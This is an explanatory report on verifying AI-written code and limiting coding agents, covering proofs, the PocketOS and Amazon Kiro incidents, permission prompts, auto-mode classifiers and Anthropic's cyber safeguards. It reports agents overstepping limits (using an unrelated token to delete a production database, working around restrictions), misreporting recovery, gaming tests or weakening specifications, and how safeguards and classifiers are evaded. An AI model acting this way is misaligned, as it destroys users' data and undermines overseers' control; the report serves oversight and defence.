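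The newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes PC³, a tool that applies the idea to language models. The tool works out which conditions must hold before each dangerous function call, and the model has to prove them, so the user doesn't need to write any formal logic. In a case study on file access, the generated code provably avoided a common flaw that lets attackers reach files outside the permitted folder.

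### Tests sample, and specifications can be too weak

A test suite only samples a program's behavior. For a program that accepts files of up to 64 MB, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so even a hundred million tests would cover almost none of them. Models also sometimes pass tests without doing the task, for instance by writing code that returns the expected answers for the known inputs.

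That trick fails against a proof that covers every input, but a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may leave out something important. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no items out of order. The checker would accept the proof even though the program is useless.

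The specification must therefore also require the same items:

- for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j];
- every value occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

Without the words "as many times", the second rule would require only that the same values occur. A program that turned [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would then satisfy the rule despite losing an item.

Even the corrected specification doesn't cover speed. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. With 20 different items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second the program could take 77 years.

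### Rice's theorem

It would be convenient to have a tool that could take any program and report whether it sorts correctly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such tool can exist. His theorem concerns what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. A property of what programs compute is nontrivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. The theorem then states:

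For any nontrivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

An algorithm decides a property of programs if it always finishes with the correct yes or no for any program. Whether a program sorts every list correctly depends on its behavior, whereas whether it is shorter than 100 lines depends on its text, and an algorithm can decide that by counting lines.

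The proof relies on Alan Turing's result from 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm D could decide some nontrivial property. Assume that a program which never gives any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property, which D could decide just as well.) Choose a program G that has the property. To find out whether some program M stops on input w, build a new program Q that does the following with any input x:

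1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Run G on x and return the result.

If M stops on w, Q computes exactly what G computes, so Q has the property. If M never stops on w, Q never gives any output, so Q lacks the property. Running D on Q would therefore determine whether M stops on w. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every M and w, so D cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the two-case proof above. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites the much larger example of CompCert, an optimizing C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Rice's theorem also means that a search for a proof may fail even when the program is correct. A team can reject generated code that arrives without a proof and have the agent write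 a simpler version that is easier to prove.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an algorithm could in principle examine them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

### From fuzz tests to proofs

The libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records any crash. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

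Anthropic and Theorem turned these existing tests into specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that the program would not fail on any input of up to 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that the program may use, which attackers can often exploit to take over the program. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code as a check.

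Freedom from crashes was a sensible specification because almost every program should have it, so nobody had to write a separate description of what each of the 123 libraries is for.

The proofs concern machine code, the instructions that a compiler produces from source code. The code was compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, using a formal model of how the processor and the Linux operating system behave. The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction.

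Attempting a proof can also expose a bug. To show that a write stays inside a buffer (a block of memory with a fixed length), Claude had to prove that the position being written to is always below the buffer's length. If some input makes the position too large, no valid proof exists, and the step where the attempt fails points to the faulty code.

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. Claude sometimes had to patch a library before it could complete the proof. Such a proof covers the patched code, so users get the guarantee only once they run the patched version.

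Proofs can also catch bugs that AI reviewers miss. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

Anthropic and Theorem also ran two experiments that covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also generated an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter matches a formal account of Python's behavior. Such a proof cannot show that the formal account describes the Python people use, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all known edge cases.

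### Compared with seL4's 20 person-years

Before language models, the best-known verified system was seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls access to memory and hardware). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

A later Google DeepMind project falls between the two in ambition. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages.

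| Project | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does exactly what its specification requires | 200,000 |
| Claude and Theorem | Programs at 239 entry points do not crash on inputs under 64 MB | About 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | Signal's code has several security properties | About 6.5 million |

The seL4 team proved a much stronger property than the absence of crashes, and much of its work went into deciding what the kernel should do. Its 20 person-years are therefore a poor baseline for the labor that Claude saved. An earlier project by Theorem is a closer comparison. AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort. By the company's own estimate, people would have needed 2.75 person-years, about 350 times as much, though the statements to prove were already in the textbook.

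Computing replaces much of the labor of writing proofs, but at least part of a proof may need to be redone after an edit or a new compiler version, because a proof about machine code applies to one exact compiled program. This is a modest burden for a stable library. A team whose agents merge dozens of changes a day would probably reserve proofs for a few critical parts.

### What the proofs take for granted

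Every proof about a program rests on assumptions about the machine and tools around it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, warned about such assumptions in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), where he described a C compiler that secretly adds a second password whenever it compiles the login program. The compiler also recognizes its own source code and adds the same trick to every new copy of itself, so the attacker can then remove the trick from the source. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong, yet every newly compiled login program accepts the secret password.

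A proof about source code has the same gap, because it assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. A proof about machine code closes the gap for the property it proves. If a compiler had introduced a memory error, Claude could not have completed the proof. But Thompson's secret password doesn't crash anything, so a login program that contained it could still be proved never to crash. Catching it would require a specification of who may log in.

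The proof checker is itself a compiled program, so Thompson's worry applies to it too. One remedy is to use several checkers, because a fault in one would then matter only if the others shared it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Faults do occur in the unproved parts of verified software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a version of zlib that its developers had verified in Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, but they found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the unproved supporting software that every Lean program needs. This is good evidence for the proofs, but a fault in the runtime can still crash a user's program. A proof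 about the complete machine code would have had to cover the runtime too.

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs also leave out programs that run several threads (parallel strands of work that share memory), and they assume that the hardware works as its model describes. The proofs apply only to the type of processor they were written for, though the bug fixes help users on any processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. They also usually load glibc, the common standard library for C, when the program starts, whereas the verified programs had a simpler one, musl, built in.

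Zellic, a security company, has begun to fill this gap with proofs for x86 programs that have glibc built in. The work is harder because glibc selects heavily optimized routines to suit the processor. Its string comparison routine has 316 instructions on the processor Zellic studied, compared with 14 in musl on RISC-V. The first published result assumes one specific processor model and does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the programmer's own code begins.

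Because of the 64 MB limit, there could still be bugs that only larger files trigger. For example, a 32-bit counter starts again from zero after about 4.3 billion, so a file of more than 4 GB might make a program reserve far too little memory. A team can avoid such bugs by rejecting any file over 64 MB before it reaches the library. That would be harmless for a web shop's product photos but impractical for a video archive.

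### Models that write their own specifications

In the late 1970s, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a proof because colleagues read it, discuss it and build on it. They thought nobody would do that for long, tedious proofs about software. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in verification partly to AI agents leaving people with less understanding of their own programs. A checker removes the need to read 180 million lines of proof, but people still have to read the specification, which a model may now write too.

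In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect recent evidence on how accurately AI models write formal specifications. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells expert verification, but most of the figures come from other researchers. In one study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% were valid Lean, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. In another study, models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems, which scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe one system, it essentially reproduced the description in a well-known paper, which had little to do with the system's code.

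A small example from the same article shows how a false claim can acquire a valid proof. Researchers gave a model this deliberately wrong step:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The correct result is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. The model's formal version restricted x to natural numbers. No natural number satisfies the condition 3ˣ = 5, and in logic a statement with an impossible condition counts as true. A software specification can fail in the same way if it applies only to inputs that never occur.

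Common ways of scoring specifications can miss such errors. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most existing work checks whether a given program satisfies the specification. A specification that is too weak passes this test easily. For example, a correct sorting program satisfies "the output is in order". A better test also includes wrong outputs, such as an empty list, and checks that the specification rejects them. A study that Tolmach and Klaus cite found that some model-written specifications accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

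People also make these mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that compares model-written specifications with reference versions, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. According to an earlier version of their results, summarized by ScienceToStartup, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and the benchmark's scoring also accepted its specifications for 81.3%. Models can do very well on small, clearly described tasks. Their much lower scores on real distributed systems are probably a better indication of how they would perform on large projects, where the requirements are scattered across code, documents and people's memories.

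An agent trying to finish a proof may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. AlphaProof Code guards against this by having one agent write the specification with a person's guidance and other agents search for proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the approved specification.

The human part of that arrangement is manageable because the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. At the pace Khojah and colleagues allowed their reviewers, reading those 26,000 lines would take about 56 hours, compared with about 14,000 hours for the proofs. Formal definitions probably take longer to read than ordinary Python, but the processor description needs checking only once for many programs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* similarly reports that most of the human work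 went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review.

Mathematicians can sometimes automate this comparison. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that when Claude proved the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a separate tool confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Without such a check, a file can state the wrong theorem. According to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Most software, such as a web shop's login page, has no standard statement to compare with.

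### Requirements that nobody has stated

The login bug shows how a proof can succeed and still leave customers locked out. Claude could easily prove that the new code removes every space from the ends of an address, and the code does exactly that. The bug would come to light only if somebody also specified that

for every stored address s, a customer who types s can log in.

An attempt to prove this would fail on the old addresses that end in a space. The hard part is thinking of the requirement before customers complain. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs like this, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

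Some qualities cannot be stated formally. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what the engine must do, but no formula can define a comfortable seat. Nor can a formula determine whether a login page will confuse elderly customers, or whether the shop should have built a feature at all. A team can specify parts of such requirements, such as a minimum text size, and let users judge the rest.

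Keles also objects to the phrase "formally verified software" because it hides which properties have been proved. He wants developers to name the properties and list the proof's assumptions. A buyer could then see, for example, that a library cannot crash on files under 64 MB on one type of processor, but that nobody has proved its answers are right.

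## The PocketOS deletion and limits on what coding agents may do

A coding agent can do harm through the commands it runs, even if it writes no faulty code. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewing the agent's code or proving it correct could not have prevented the loss, because the agent caused it with a single request to Railway, which hosted the database.

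### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave the most detailed account the next day. He describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential that did not work.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is Railway's name for a unit of storage.
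3. For that it needed an access token, a string of characters that a program uses like a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services.
5. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and its backups.

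The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete data. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

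Railway recovered the data that weekend. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took about 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Some accounts, such as Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), leave out the recovery, which makes the permanent damage look much worse than it was.

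### Railway's version

Railway responded a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by one of its engineers, Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He and Crane agree on the main events but differ on two points.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice clear. Crane also wrote that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Both accounts of the backups can be true, since Crane was describing the ones that customers can see and manage.

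Nobody disputes that the API deleted the volume at once, while customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. A Railway employee publicly explained this difference in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Each side had a motive to blame the other, since Crane's company had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and Railway was promoting its service to people who use agents. Railway's admissions about the token page and the missing delay are therefore stronger evidence than either side's complaints.

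### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The model can list its commands correctly because they are in the conversation from which it generates the answer, but its stated reasons may be a plausible story produced afterward. An angry question also makes an apology more likely.

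The agent also wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. However, the safety rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, although its purpose clearly did. As Crane points out, even a perfectly worded rule in a prompt only makes an action less likely. He wants the services that agents call to enforce the limits instead.

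*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines such losses from an insurer's point of view, recommends reconstructing events from logs, the state of the database and backup records. It also covers a July 2025 incident at Replit, another maker of coding agents, in which an agent reportedly destroyed production data despite an instruction to freeze the code, then gave misleading information about recovery. A user who believes such information may not try to restore data that still exists.

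*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents involving AI agents, 67 of them with coding agents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Among incidents in real use, data loss was the most common harm (32 of 72). People used agents far more in 2026 and may have reported more of what went wrong, so these counts do not show that individual agents became more dangerous.

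### Narrow credentials and separate systems

Before an API carries out a command, it should check that the token is genuine and that the token permits the requested action on the requested resource. PocketOS's token passed the second check because it permitted everything. The table shows what the same command would have done with other tokens.

| What the token permits | Could the agent delete the production volume? |
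|---|---|
| Everything in the account (the actual token) | Yes |
| Everything in staging | No |
| Everything in production | Yes |
| Domain settings only | No |

Abdelwahab writes that the right scope already existed. But the narrower tokens he describes mostly restrict access to one workspace, project or environment. If PocketOS needed its token to manage the live service's domains, a production-only token would still have allowed the deletion. Crane proposes also limiting tokens by operation, which would have prevented it.

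The agent was working in staging, but staging and production were not really separate, because a file the agent could read held a token for both. To separate them, a team has to give each its own credentials and store the production ones where the agent cannot read them. If the web shop's agent works on a copy of the shop with invented customer records, on a machine with no production token, the worst it can do is delete those invented records. The drawback is that some bugs, like the login bug, appear only with real data.

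### Sandboxes and allowed addresses

The sandbox in Claude Code uses operating system controls to let commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and to block network access unless the user allows a particular address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the sandbox made safe.

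Such a sandbox might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The agent could still have read the file with the token. Its request to Railway would have been blocked by default, but a developer who deploys software on Railway might well have allowed that address. Allowing an address allows requests to every function there, so the agent could have sent a deletion request as well as deployed software. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, addresses the problem of agents reading tokens by keeping credentials outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) where the agent's code runs.

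A sandbox's protection also depends on how it is set up. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's own file tools and connected tool servers run outside this particular sandbox, and that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. In October 2026, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

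### Confirmations, delays and backups

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would not prevent this because an agent can type the name too. A code sent to a person's phone would work if the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

Delaying deletions means nobody has to judge the command in advance. Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have let him undo the deletion himself. A delay helps much less with damage that people are slow to notice. If an agent removed the spaces from the web shop's stored addresses, 48 hours might pass before a customer complained. Railway's delay also covers deleted volumes but not edited records.

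Backups allow recovery from both kinds of damage if they are independent, meaning that a credential able to delete the data cannot also delete the backup. Railway's offsite backups were independent, but the ones in PocketOS's volume were not. The amount of data lost then depends on the age of the newest independent backup. With an independent copy made every night, PocketOS could have lost at most about a day of bookings, and could have started the restoration itself instead of waiting for Railway.

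Logs help a team repair the damage from a deletion, although they do not prevent one. If a system outside the agent's control records each command, when it ran and which token it used, the team can check what else the agent touched and revoke the right token.

### Why people stop reading permission prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts pay less attention to each one.

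Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off altogether.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic built to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

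The published counts are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. However, the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People guarding their own production database would probably do better. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands and sells the product that performed better.

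### A classifier that decides which actions may proceed

Anthropic calls the replacement auto mode. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without checks, because reading changes nothing and edits are easy to undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's comments, so the agent cannot use comments to argue for approval.

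The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans toward blocking. If it blocks the action, the second reasons at greater length and can allow it. Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
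|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces needless blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also lets through more actions that should be blocked. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. It might, for example, treat a request to "clean up" a change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

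The PocketOS case closely resembles a pattern that Anthropic designed the classifier to block, in which an agent gets a login error and starts searching for other tokens. In Claude Code, reading the file with the token might not have triggered a check, but the delete command would have. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the classifier would probably have blocked the command. The classifier is less reliable when the user's wishes are unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version had a miss rate of 81% in an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks.

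Results from real use also favor auto mode, though less decisively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them. People are more likely to pay attention to a prompt about deleting a production database if it is the first prompt they see that day than if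 it is the sixtieth.

### Amazon's Kiro incident

In December 2025, an agent reportedly caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that shows customers their cloud costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

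Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries, and that a person or any other tool could have caused the same problem. It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

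These accounts differ mainly over what to call the cause. In its reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also described excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a live system to fix a fault. The label matters little for prevention, since narrower permissions would have stopped either of them. AWS responded by requiring peer review for access to production.

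The Financial Times also reported that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error, but later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements are consistent if, as it had also told the newspaper, the second event did not affect a service that AWS customers use.

A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned outages at Amazon's retail site. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon said it had introduced no such requirement and that AI-written code had caused none of the outages. It said only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer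 bad advice based on an outdated internal page. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both versions.

It is unclear whether the rule took effect. The newspaper had seen the note, which is good evidence that somebody at least proposed the rule. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from the meeting document before the meeting, so the plans may also have changed. A rule covering every AI-assisted change would have given senior engineers a long queue of approvals, with the same risk of fatigue as permission prompts. The peer review that AWS adopted is narrower and applies only to production access.

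### What 203 developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September of that year.

| Safeguard | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Require approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
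| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

The most common safeguard is the one that depends most on attention, yet 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, which is how the PocketOS agent got its token, 21% often approved without close review.

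Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the gap remained. Developers who inspected the exact edits in a change were more careful about several types of action, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that agents should show what a command will affect before asking for approval.

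The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, not a representative sample. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without much thought can also be sensible.

The low figure for logging is harder to excuse, because nobody has to read a log until something goes wrong. When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, 35% of the answers mentioned being able to see what the agent does and why, and one respondent asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log".

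## Anthropic's limits on code for hacking

Sandboxes and narrow permissions protect a team from its own agent, but they don't stop someone who uses an agent to attack other people's systems, because the attacker chooses the permissions. The company that builds the model can still limit what the model writes and who may use it. In 2026 Anthropic tried several such limits, mainly on exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to do something the software's owner does not allow.

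### From 11 partners to general release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first.

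| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Selected organizations get Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | Everyone gets Fable 5; selected organizations get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 after a US government order |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code for any user |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access |
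| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 replace the earlier pair |

Each Fable and Mythos pair is one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. Later that month it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise, so they would block many harmless requests until Anthropic could refine them.

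The suspension came three days after the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past the safeguards. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its tests later showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

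### A jump in exploiting flaws more than in finding them

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Anthropic's tests of later models show a similar pattern. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares the new model, with its safeguards off, to Mythos 5 and Opus 5, a model from the tier below.

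| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a memory flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Took control of the program in the same test | 4 cases | 13 cases | 17 cases |
| Wrote a working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models found flaws about equally often but differed greatly in how often they could turn one into an attack. The Firefox test left out the browser's own sandbox and some other defenses, so the 98.0% does not mean that Mythos 5.1 could break into nearly any real browser.

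Restricting only the top model doesn't work for long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, released about five weeks after Mythos 5.1, scored 67.6% and 81.3% on two cybersecurity tests with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore has to put safeguards on its cheaper models as well.

### What each restriction acts on

| Restriction | What it acts on |
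|---|---|
| Withholding | Whether anyone outside a chosen group can use the model |
| Refusal training | The model's own tendency to help with a harmful request |
| Classifiers | Each conversation, including the model's output |
| Routing | Which model answers |
| Verified access | Which safeguards apply to a particular user |
| Results-only products | What the user receives |

A request to Fable 5.1 for an exploit goes through these steps:

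1. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block Fable's answer.
4. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

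The classifiers fired consistently in every hacking test that Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1, so its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. The company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than the older model. For a user with a harmless request, routing the request to Opus 4.8 is better than refusing it, because Opus 4.8 can still do much of the work. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up this routing themselves.

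The notice matters for oversight because someone who knows that a weaker model answered can rephrase, complain or apply for access. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also planned at Fable 5's launch to give users weaker answers to some questions about building frontier AI models, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and dropped the plan within 48 hours.

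Classifiers can miss an attack split across many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic keeps most Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days so that it can look for such attacks afterward.

### The same code for attacker and defender

Suppose the web shop has just fixed the SQL injection flaw that let a stranger read every customer's orders. A careful developer adds a test that sends the attacker's input to the shop and checks that the orders stay private. A thief would send the same text to the live site of a shop that had not fixed the flaw. The developer and the thief could make identical requests to a code generator, because the difference lies in who owns the shop and who gave permission. Escape, a security company, says that when defenders ask a model to find a broken authorization check and prove that it is exploitable, they are in effect describing an attack.

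Anthropic sorts requests into four categories according to how much they help each side.

| Category | Examples | Intended response from Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
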